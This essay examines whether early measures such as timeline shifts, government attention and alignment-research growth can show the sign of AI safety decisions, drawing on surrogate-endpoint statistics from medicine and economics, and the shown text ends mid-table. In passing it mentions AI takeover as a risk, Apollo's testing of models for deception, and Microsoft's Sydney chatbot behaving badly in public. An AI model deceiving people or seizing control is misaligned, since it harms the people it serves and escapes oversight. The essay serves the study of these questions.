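# Can AI safety decisions be scored before the outcome is known? Early measures and what they can show

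## Which decisions are to be scored, and what would a score mean?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. It began more than two decades ago as a debate among academics and on internet forums. Since then, people in the field have founded companies, given away large sums, published training methods, lobbied governments and taught newcomers, expecting these actions to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. In hindsight, informed people disagree sharply about those decisions.

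Judgments of the field's overall record differ widely. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) gave as her best guess that groups working on global catastrophic risks have been "very positive on net". In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) called the field's record of steering AI "abysmal". Both verdicts have weaknesses. Bergal offers hers as an overall impression and says she is leaving out the detail. She also makes grants at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has funded much of the work she is judging. Landau-Taylor sees no reason to expect superintelligent machines soon, so he judges the field by its own goal of slowing AI down. He argues that it instead inspired and financed the companies that sped AI up.

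Disagreement is just as wide over a single grant, but understanding it requires three terms. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends on effects, so a system can be very capable without yet qualifying. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do now. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend.

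In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) asked readers of an online forum about the consequences of such funding. Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best the foundation had ever made. It had bought a board seat, and with it some influence over OpenAI. Another reader, Nick Laing, thought the grant could have done far more harm than good if it had sped up the race to dangerous AI by even a tiny fraction.

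Greenblatt then put numbers on the trade-off. He would gladly accept the grant if it made the race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment, though he suspected the true speed-up was far larger. Laing's instinct was that even a 0.1 percent speed-up would do more harm than a 5 percent gain in focus would do good, but he said a decent counterargument could change his mind. The two men could therefore have agreed on every fact about the grant and still disagreed about whether it helped. They differ on how much added focus on alignment would make up for a given speed-up, which nobody has measured.

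### The decisions

Five kinds of decision are at issue, each with a dated example.

- Founding a company: Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit which, in the words of the grant-maker Good Ventures, "focuses on building safe artificial intelligence".
- Funding a company: in March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended the OpenAI grant, $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work.
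- Publishing a training method: in 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the behaviour that people prefer when they compare samples of it.
- Calling for a pause: in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months.
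- Training new researchers: since late 2022 Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith have led MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors.

These examples are connected, which makes each one harder to score. Musk and Sutskever signed an earlier open letter at a Future of Life Institute conference months before they helped to found OpenAI. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Someone who thinks Anthropic has been good for the world will be tempted to give some of the credit to OpenAI, and someone who thinks OpenAI has been a disaster will want to partly blame the conference.

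RLHF's inventors meant it as alignment research. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj points out that it also turned language models from machines that continue a text into helpful assistants, and so became essential to building the systems its inventors worried about. The same paper therefore counts as both a safety advance and an accelerant of AI development. He concedes that all of it might have happened anyway.

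### What a sign is

The final outcome is how the arrival of transformative AI turns out, above all whether it ends in catastrophe. Let p₁ be the probability of a good final outcome given the decision, and p₀ the probability had nobody taken it. The sign of the decision is positive if p₁ is greater than p₀ and negative if p₁ is less than p₀.

A sign error is judging a decision's effect to be positive when it was negative, or the reverse. This is worse than misjudging the size of the effect. A funder who thinks a mildly useful programme is extremely useful wastes some money, but one who mistakes a harmful programme for a useful one will pay for more harm, and will pay more the better the programme does on its own terms.

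Most of the difficulty is in estimating p₀, because it describes a world that never existed. The counterfactual effect of a decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Sometimes people close to the events are confident about that effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Usually the effect is less clear. Landau-Taylor gives a long list of who inspired, introduced and financed whom in the early days of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the list doesn't show how soon somebody else would have built similar companies.

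Dates can settle a little about what a grant caused. OpenAI was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy's grant arrived, so the grant can't have brought it into existence, although some critics seem to write as if it had. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* makes this correction and adds that Karnofsky, as a board member, kept bringing safety and governance to the leadership's attention, but that it is "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence".

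A score also depends on which indirect effects it counts. A critic who blames the AI safety movement for the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is counting very indirect effects. By the same rule, the movement should get credit for today's public concern about AI risk, for the institutes that test models, and for the people inside the companies who argue for caution. Many verdicts on the field, both favorable and unfavorable, come from counting indirect harms but not indirect benefits, or the reverse.

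### Three questions that people run together

When someone says that the 2017 grant was a good or a bad decision, they may be answering any of three different questions.

One question is whether the decision was reasonable when the foundation made it. The answer depends only on what people knew in March 2017 and how well they reasoned from it. Critics were already arguing about this within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI mainly gained social endorsement as a safety-minded project. A reader can weigh that objection without knowing anything about ChatGPT. This may be the only one of the three questions that anyone can answer properly today.

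Being right about AI bears on this question much more than on the others. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls attending a 2015 conference full of talk about AI risk and then writing an article that treated the concern as a distraction from global poverty. He now says he was badly wrong. This is good evidence that the people he met had sound reasons for taking AI seriously, but weak evidence that what they did about it helped. In reply, henryaj argues that a person can correctly foresee a danger and, by acting on that foresight, bring it closer.

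A score could also measure what the decision has caused so far. That can be checked against facts, but the result depends on when it is checked. In July 2023 a commenter on Remmelt's post noted that OpenAI had just promised 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over four years, and judged that the grant had been worth making. Will Aldred replied in November that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time it was made, while the amount used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, it would be roughly 311 times larger after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a tenth of one percent of the 2027 amount. Also in November, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job. One of the directors involved was Helen Toner, who held Karnofsky's former seat, according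 to Landau-Taylor. Readers could take the episode as proof that the seat had mattered or that it had backfired, and either way the July judgment looked premature.

The remaining question is how the decision will affect the final outcome. This is the question people care about, and the one the word "sign" refers to. Nobody can observe this effect yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and the outcome is still open. Some people in the field fear that the outcome is already decided, but *Have we already lost?* (2026) concludes that the AI safety community has not passed a point of no return.

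Waiting for the outcome would help only to a limited extent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision raised the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 12 percent. Its sign is negative, but there would still be an 88 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and survivors would then be inclined to thank whoever made the decision. History runs only once, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a shift of two percentage points. Survivors would know much more than anyone does today about which dangers were real and which precautions worked, which would narrow the argument, but they would still have to infer p₀.

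People who have thought hard about whether AI safety work does more good than harm tend to give odds close to even. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) puts about 60 percent on the field having been net positive so far, and says he would easily change that estimate. He also quotes Karnofsky, who is enthusiastic about AI safety work but thinks the odds of it turning out positive are "worse than 51/49". Karnofsky says he has to live with the possibility that his own ultimate impact will be negative.

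### Early measures and the four tests

An early measure is something observable before transformative AI arrives that stands in for the final outcome, which can't yet be observed. Funders already use such measures. When Open Philanthropy reviewed a grant meant to help the AI safety field grow, it called the grant's success "somewhat difficult to assess" and asked, among other things, whether the field had grown as expected and which projects its money was responsible for. In a later summary of its achievements, the foundation listed greater awareness of AI risk as a result of its early commitment.

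Four early measures come up again and again in arguments over the decisions listed above:

- the timeline shift, which is how much earlier or later transformative AI arrives because of a decision (before the arrival this is an estimate, drawn from the pace of progress so far);
- how many frontier developers there are, and how seriously they take safety;
- how much attention governments pay to AI and its risks;
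- how fast alignment research grows.

These measures all sound like they should matter, but that isn't enough to tell from them whether a decision helped or did harm. An early measure has to pass four tests, for reasons statisticians worked out in medicine, where doctors often have to judge a drug before they know whether it helps patients live longer.

A score should be measurable, meaning that two people with the same evidence should arrive at roughly the same figure. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60 percent named a programme or organisation that her team was funding among the top four influences on their careers. This is evidence about how the field grows, but Bergal herself says it is weak, because the team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating and respondents knew which funder was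 asking.

A measure may change for many reasons, so a change may be hard to trace to a particular decision. Greenblatt guessed that people with safety motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. He also said that the 2017 grant was not responsible for most of them being there. Even someone who accepts his figure can attribute only a small and unknown part of it to the grant.

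A measure can't show whether a decision was good unless we know which direction of change is good. Lobbyists who try to interest governments in AI risk expect that attention to bring restraint. Landau-Taylor expects the opposite, at least in the United States, and predicts that a government that comes to believe AI is all-important will spend heavily on it for military purposes. Both sides would agree that a lobbying campaign had increased attention, but one would score it positively and the other negatively.

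A measure should cover the main ways a decision affects the final outcome, because a decision can score well while its largest effect goes unmeasured. Schmied lists several effects that a measure could miss. Safety research can give a company's products a false air of security, and activists can turn a neutral public against the cause. Work that keeps AI systems under human control can sour relations with those systems. It can also make it easier for a small group of humans to seize power, which he thinks might be worse than a takeover by AI. He adds that any of this work may speed up AI progress through the ideas, talent and publicity it generates. A score based on the number of alignment papers would be positive whether these effects were trivial or decisive, because the count includes none of them.

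## When does an early measure reveal the sign of a later effect?

A scan can show within months whether a cancer patient's tumour has shrunk, but the patient may live for years, so a trial may report tumour size first and survival later. Medical statisticians call this kind of early measure a surrogate endpoint. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, contrast surrogates with outcomes that matter in themselves, which are how patients feel, how well they function and whether they survive. Economists use surrogates too, as when they judge a school policy by test scores long before the pupils earn any wages. The early measures for AI safety are surrogates for the final outcome, so the statisticians' results, including the discouraging ones, apply to them.

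### The heart trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with many extra beats die more often, so suppressing the beats with drugs seemed sensible. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this treatment saves lives.

By the end of March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 patients. Each first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75 percent), and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to that drug or a placebo. So every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug, as judged by the early measure.

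The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Disturbed heart rhythm caused most of the deaths, 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs had increased the kind of death that doctors hoped they would prevent. If the drugs had no effect on such deaths, chance would produce a gap this wide only about four times in 10,000.

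Estimates of deaths outside the trial are much less certain than the trial's own count. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) repeats a 1997 claim that flecainide, sold as Tambocor, killed more than 50,000 people. Any such figure depends on how many people took the drug and how closely they resembled the trial's patients. CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's use, criticizes doctors for later applying the result to quite different heart conditions, for which they had no direct data. Similarly, what any early measure predicts in one group of cases may not hold in another.

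### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a good surrogate. As Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, quotes it, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should be equivalent to a test of whether it affects the true endpoint. To get that equivalence Prentice asked for a condition that is easy to write down. Let T be the treatment (1 for patients who get it, 0 for the others), S the early measure and Y the final outcome. Then

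P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

In words, the condition is that once you know the measure's value, learning whether the patient was treated doesn't help you predict the outcome. The heart drugs fall far short of this. A doctor who knew only that a patient had few extra beats would have predicted a fairly low risk of death. If the doctor then learned that flecainide was the reason, they should have predicted a higher risk.

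Suppose the measure is the number of alignment researchers and the treatment is a grant. If two worlds have equally many researchers, but a grant paid for some of them in only one world, Prentice's condition requires the chance of a good final outcome to be the same in both. The condition fails if the grant affected that chance in any other way. The 2017 grant to OpenAI also bought a board seat and, according to its critics, gave the company a reputation for caution, so the number of researchers could not have satisfied the condition for that grant.

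The condition is useful because it permits a calculation. Suppose it holds and a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. The effect on the outcome is then

E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = Σₛ E[Y | S=s] × (P(S=s | T=1) − P(S=s | T=0)).

For each value of the measure S, we subtract the share of untreated cases that reach it from the share of treated cases that do, multiply the difference by the average outcome Y at that value, and add the results. We can do this before the treated cases' outcomes are known, but we need the average Y at every value of S, which can only come from cases where both S and Y were observed.

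Knowing that the treatment raises the measure and that a higher measure is good for the outcome is not enough to conclude that the treatment improves the outcome.

### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) showed that a treatment can have a negative effect on the outcome even when it has a positive effect on the measure and the measure has a positive effect on the outcome. The paper called this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur with surrogates that satisfy the standard criteria. Such a surrogate fails what Ma and colleagues call the minimal requirement, which is to get the sign of the effect right even if the size is off.

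*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) identifies three ways the paradox can arise: the treatment affects the outcome without going through the measure, something else causes both the measure and the outcome, or the treatment changes the measure in different cases from those where changing the measure improves the outcome.

**An effect that bypasses the measure.** Here is an invented example. A grant trains new alignment researchers, and their work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. Some of the same people also make AI systems more capable, which brings transformative AI forward by two months. Suppose each month of lost preparation time adds 0.2 points of risk. The speed-up then adds 0.4 points, and the grant as a whole raises the risk:

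−0.3 + (2 × 0.2) = +0.1 points.

The grant increases the number of researchers, and more researchers make the world safer, other things equal. But someone who judged the grant by that count would get the sign of its effect wrong. The grant breaks even at a speed-up of a month and a half, and counting researchers more carefully doesn't help determine whether the actual speed-up is larger or smaller than that.

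An early measure can predict a later effect because both have the same cause. Suppose that companies whose leaders worry about AI publish many alignment papers and also hold back dangerous models. The number of papers a company publishes would then predict its caution, as long as nobody was trying to change that number. If a funder paid a careless company to publish more papers, the company would not become more cautious, because the money would not make its leaders more worried. If the papers also made the company's products look safer than they are, the funder would have done harm.

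**A treatment can move the measure in the wrong cases** even if it affects the outcome only through the measure. In this example, again with invented numbers, a lobbying campaign tries to raise government attention to AI, and we score the outcome so that higher is better.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Campaign's effect on attention | Effect of one unit of attention on the outcome | Campaign's effect on the outcome |
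|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that had ignored AI | 60% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Governments already alert to AI | 40% | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

For example, governments that had ignored AI might respond to the campaign by starting military programmes. Governments already alert to AI would use extra attention well, but the campaign gives them none. The campaign raises attention by 0.6 on average, and a unit of attention is worth an average of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = +0.6. An analyst who multiplied the two averages would predict a gain of 0.36. The true effect is a loss of 0.6, because the campaign raises attention only where attention does harm.

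The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated, and here the campaign's reach and the value of attention are strongly negatively correlated. Transformative AI arrives only once, so the "cases" can be different ways the world might turn out, rather than countries. A funder is in the same position as the campaign if they think attention is 60 percent likely to backfire and can raise it only in the cases where it does.

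A treatment that helps on average can still harm many of the people who get it. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the treatment never lowers the measure for anyone and a higher measure never hurts anyone. The average effect on the outcome is positive, at 0.03, yet 23.5 percent of people do worse with the treatment than without it. Their real example is warfarin, a blood thinner that substantially reduces strokes but causes some patients to bleed to death. Likewise, a decision about AI could raise the chance of a good final outcome and still cause a catastrophe.

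VanderWeele also gave conditions that are sufficient to rule out the paradox on average. Ma and colleagues state them formally, with W for the unmeasured common causes. In every kind of case W:

- a higher measure never makes the expected outcome worse;
- with the measure held fixed, the treatment never makes the expected outcome worse;
- the treatment never makes high values of the measure less likely.

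If all three requirements hold, the treatment can't do harm on average in any kind of case, so it can't do harm on average overall. They are less strict than Prentice's condition in one respect, because the measure may miss some of the treatment's effects as long as none of those are harmful. The invented grant fails the second requirement because it speeds up AI however many researchers there are, and the invented campaign fails the first.

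In practice people check these things by judgment. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, an article on judging disease from images of the eye, turns VanderWeele's three routes into questions and allows more confidence in a surrogate if the answer to each is "probably not". It calls this a subjective assessment. For eye scans, doctors at least have some biology to go on. But many informed people would answer "probably" if asked whether a grant to an AI company might do harm that a count of researchers misses, and a fair number would answer "certainly".

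### The surrogate index

One response to these problems is to use many early measures at once and weight them using past data. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed this method for economics, where a job programme or school reform may take a decade to show its full effect. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, illustrate it with a cash transfer to the parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether the transfer leads more children to finish high school by 18, but they have data only up to age 10. They proceed as follows.

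1. They find records of other children who are already 18, and who also had their school enrolment, test scores and height recorded at 10. From these they estimate how well the three early measures predict graduation, which gives a weight for each.
2. They apply the weights to the children in the experiment. Each child gets a predicted chance of graduating, which is that child's surrogate index.
3. They compare the average prediction for children whose parents got the money with the average for the rest. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

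With simple linear weights, this amounts to multiplying the transfer's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and adding up the results.

The answer is correct under three assumptions. The treatment must be as good as randomly assigned once the researchers adjust for background characteristics. The early measures together must satisfy Prentice's condition. The measures must also predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability and say that earlier work on surrogates relied on it without stating it.

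Their main test uses GAIN, a job training programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, a lottery selected 4,405 people to take part and left out 1,040. The researchers have nine years (36 quarters) of employment records, which show that taking part raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the whole period. They then set aside the later Riverside outcomes and tried to recover this figure from the early quarters alone. The past cases were 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, for whom they used the outcomes but ignored who had received the training.

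| Quarters of early data used | Estimate from the early employment effect alone | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

All figures are percentage points, and the true effect is 6.4. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, so the programme had a large early effect that later faded. Assuming that the early gain would last gives an estimate nearly double the true effect. The index was far more accurate because it used records from the other counties to estimate how well early employment tends to predict employment years later. With six quarters of data, it came within 0.3 points of the effect measured over nine years.

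This result is impressive, but nobody could have known beforehand that six quarters would be enough, and after one quarter the index was off by more than five points. The researchers suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that a new programme can use one that has already worked.

Because the researchers had the full records, they could check their assumptions directly. Prentice's condition looked tolerable once they used six quarters of data, but comparability did not. People in Riverside had somewhat different later employment from people elsewhere with the same early measures and backgrounds, and the gap was too large to put down to chance. The estimate still came out well. Researchers usually don't have the full records, and without them the three assumptions jointly have no testable implications, so they have to be taken on trust.

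The researchers also calculated which effects on employment would be consistent with the data if they dropped one assumption. Without Prentice's condition, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. With Prentice's condition but without comparability, it could be anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so dropping either assumption means the data can't determine the sign of the effect, even in a randomised experiment with thousands of participants and a year and a half of data.

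### How well the index does elsewhere

Bernard and colleagues tested the method on nine randomised trials from development economics, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants, deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan and a programme to empower women and girls in Bangladesh. For each trial, they first estimated the long-term effect from the observed long-term outcome. They then hid that outcome, predicted it from the early measures, and compared the two estimates of the effect.

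The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and it did so with every estimation method they tried. They attribute this to missing surrogates and to errors in the model that predicts the outcome. They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. If that is right, a positive index means the true effect is also positive.

I'd be wary of relying on the downward bias outside these trials. When the Global Priorities Institute (2023), the Oxford centre where the project began, posted the paper on a forum, Bernard told a reader that the bias is purely an empirical result. He expects it in many applications, but no theorem guarantees it. In some settings the bias should go the other way. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers past cases in which an early success attracted further investment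 that improved the long-term outcome. The index attributes that improvement to the early measure, so it overestimates the long-term effect of a new treatment that gets no such follow-up. AI safety grows in this way, since a promising early result tends to bring in more grants.

Bernard and colleagues also found that the size of the bias did not depend on how accurately the early measures predicted the outcome in the past data. This weakens the case for trusting an early measure because it correlates well with good results. CAST had already shown that predicting who will do well is different from predicting what a treatment will do.

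More recent papers try to use weaker assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden common causes by using other variables that reflect them, and recovers the experimental results of the Job Corps training programme where the standard index is biased. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) works out the range of effects that remains possible if Prentice's condition fails. Both methods still need data that include the long-term outcome.

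### The records that AI lacks

The surrogate index needs two sets of cases, and it is worth setting them beside what exists for AI.

| Set of cases | Treatment or decision | Early measures | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, the place to be judged | Known, and random | Known | Not needed |
| The other three places | Not needed | Known | Known after nine years |
| AI safety decisions so far | Known, but not random | Known in part | Not yet observable |
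| Past arrivals of transformative AI | None | None | None |

The last row is a problem because learning how much weight an early measure deserves requires cases where both the measure and the final outcome were recorded. No such case exists for transformative AI, and collecting data more carefully on today's decisions will not create one. Forecasts can stand in for the missing weights, but they record people's expectations, which nobody has yet been able to check against the outcome.

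Researchers could study how governments, companies and scientists behaved before nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, and which early signs were associated with good results. This may teach us a good deal about how institutions respond to danger. But using these cases to weight an early measure for AI would require assuming comparability, meaning that a given level of government attention, for example, leads to the same results for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. Comparability failed a statistical test even among four places in one state running the same programme in the same decade.

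The length of the wait is a smaller problem. The forum reader asked Bernard how the method would do over a hundred or a thousand years, and he said he would like to see someone try it on economic history. Transformative AI may well arrive within the 5 to 20 years that his nine trials covered. The method could be tested on those trials because they recorded later outcomes for thousands of people, but the arrival of transformative AI will add only one case.

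According to *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, VanderWeele thought the best of four ways to evaluate a surrogate may be to pool many completed studies and see whether effects on the surrogate track effects on the true endpoint. Cancer researchers can do this because they have many finished trials, but AI safety researchers have none.

A weaker test is to check an early measure against a later one that also comes before the arrival of transformative AI. If a programme reports that its graduates intend to work on alignment, anyone can count how many do five years later. If a campaign claims that attention leads to laws, anyone can check whether laws followed. Such checks can show that a measure predicts nothing, and funders could do many more of them. They don't test the last step, from laws or researchers to the final outcome, which is where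 the worst disagreements are.

### What the four tests ask for

The four tests from the previous section each protect one part of this reasoning.

*Measurement.* The weights from past cases are useless if the measure means something different in the new ones. Athey and colleagues assume that a variable present in both sets of data records the same thing in each. They also discuss measures that capture the important quantity badly. If an education programme works by improving skills, and researchers have only the results of a written and an oral exam, using both exams leaves less bias than using one, but some remains. This is a good reason to look at several early measures of AI safety together, although doing so does not help if they all miss the same thing.

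*Attribution* is the arrow from the decision to the measure. In CAST and in Riverside, random assignment established it. The board seat at OpenAI had no control group, but some decisions could have one. A training programme with more good applicants than places could draw lots for the last places and compare the winners with the losers a few years later. That would give solid evidence of how many researchers the programme adds, and most of the decisions in dispute lack evidence that strong.

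An early measure can mislead about the direction of a later effect when a common cause drives both, or when a treatment moves the measure in the wrong cases. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. In past data, people who click on an informative advertisement often go on to buy the product, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. A clickbait advertisement then gets many clicks but no sales. For AI, even if attention or research has gone with good results before, one still has to argue that the attention or research a particular decision adds is the helpful kind.

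*Coverage.* Prentice's condition requires complete coverage, which no measure of AI safety will have. Athey and colleagues derive bounds that suggest a more attainable standard. Suppose that comparability holds and that the treatment's effects outside the measures never exceed c in size. Then the true effect lies within c of the estimate from the index, so if the estimate is larger than c in size, its sign is right. If nobody can put a limit on c and the outcome is also unbounded, the data can't rule out an effect of any size, positive or negative.

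Anyone who scores a decision as positive because of an early measure has to show that the effects the measure leaves out are too small to reverse the sign. In the invented grant, where new researchers lowered the risk by 0.3 points, that means showing that the grant's other effects raised it by less than 0.3 points. If each month sooner adds 0.2 points, the grant must have brought transformative AI forward by less than about six weeks.

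## How far did a decision move the arrival of transformative AI, and is later better?

Critics of the 2017 grant to OpenAI and critics of RLHF make the same charge, that the decision brought dangerous AI closer. The timeline shift measures how much closer, and it looks like the easiest of the early measures to work with because its unit is time. People have estimated it for several decisions, with results ranging from days to years. Most of these estimates are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. AGI can stand in for transformative AI here.

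### ChatGPT, in weeks

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published a defence of that work. He made a "wild" guess that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of three years is a little over three days, which is consistent with his other guess that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

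A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger. ChatGPT alone, he estimated, had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and so done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. He credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano found the figure unreasonable, and the critic defended it with a chain of guesses:

1. Companies and investors would put $200–500 billion into AI in 2023.
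2. That total could vary by about 50 percent depending on the year, and about half of the variation came from which products took off. Products therefore accounted for $50–125 billion.
3. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product of recent years, so it could plausibly account for $10 billion, or 8 to 20 percent of the products' share.

Christiano hadn't realised how broadly the critic was defining AI investment. Against a total of $200–500 billion, the extra $10 billion is only 2 to 5 percent, and he said he could probably agree with that. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed that the big companies together would spend more like $50 billion. But the critic had worked out ChatGPT's effect as a share of the total, so a smaller total would lower the dollar figure and leave the share at 2 to 5 percent.

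If progress were proportional to spending, one year with 2 to 5 percent more money would bring every later milestone forward by 2 to 5 percent of a year, or one to two and a half weeks. Christiano expected diminishing returns, so he guessed a speedup of less than a week if the extra money came in a single year, and one to two weeks if total investment rose by that much more generally. Allowing for other effects, he thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

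The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's one to two, and most of the gap comes from one multiplier. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go much more directly into building AGI than the average dollar spent on AI, so he counted it three to five times as much. That multiplier alone raises Christiano's estimate to three to ten weeks. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically, and from his belief that the new money would add to other investment and not just displace it. He acknowledged that the multiplier had little basis. It started from an older guess, which he called random, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on trying to build it.

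The other disagreement was about replaceability, or how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. Christiano thought the public had underestimated language models and would have stopped doing so even without ChatGPT, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4. He therefore wanted to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have drawn in the same $10 billion a year without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT added only about $3 billion. The critic replied that in the year and a half before ChatGPT, no other company had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

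In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved badly enough in public to make news, and the two disagreed about why. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it with the best alternative to RLHF, and he took the result as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had done the training poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. So although Microsoft had apparently done without RLHF, the case didn't settle how replaceable RLHF was.

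Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from an AI safety company, argues that small speed-ups matter more than they look because AI progress is roughly exponential, so a small early push has large effects later. But suppose capability doubles every year, and a discovery raises it by 5 percent today. Every later threshold then arrives earlier by ln(1.05)/ln(2) years, or about 3.7 weeks, however far off the threshold is. The capability gap between the two curves keeps growing, but the time gap stays the same. For a small push to bring AGI forward by a lot, it has to raise the growth rate itself, for example by drawing in investors who then stay. The critic makes this claim about the race, and it needs its own evidence.

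Conjecture also warns that if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations add up. This seems right. If their effects are independent, a hundred people who each bring AGI forward by three days together bring it forward by 300 days.

### OpenAI, in years

In another forum thread, a commenter estimated that the world would have got something like ChatGPT 3 to 7 years later if OpenAI had neither scaled up GPT-2 into GPT-3 nor invested in RLHF. The commenter called this eyeballing, and reasoned that few organisations were in a position to make those bets and fewer still would have made them soon. The commenter also mentions that Google had trained PaLM, a language model that was probably the most powerful in the world for a time, though Google didn't release it as a product. This counts against the upper end of the estimate.

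Three to seven years is around 20 times the critic's figure for ChatGPT, but the two figures are compatible because they measure different things.

| Who estimated it | What they imagine away | What then arrives later | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| His critic | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
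| Greenblatt | Safety-minded people working at OpenAI | Advanced AI | 6 months–3 years |
| Forum commenter | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | A system like ChatGPT | 3–7 years |

Christiano and his critic imagine a world in which GPT-3 and its successors exist but one product does not, whereas the commenter removes several years of OpenAI's work, including the model that ChatGPT was built on. The last row also has a different milestone. A five-year delay in getting ChatGPT would delay AGI by five years only if nobody could have made up the time, and how much others could have made up depends on what limits progress.

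### A forecast as a measuring instrument

Nobody can observe when transformative AI would have arrived without ChatGPT. The closest public estimates of the expected date are forecasts, and the best known are on Metaculus, which combines the predictions of many volunteers. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is one such question, about a system well short of transformative AI. About 1,800 people have answered it. The median, the date that the combined forecast treats as equally likely to be too early or too late, has moved as follows.

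| When the forecast was read | Median date |
|---|---|
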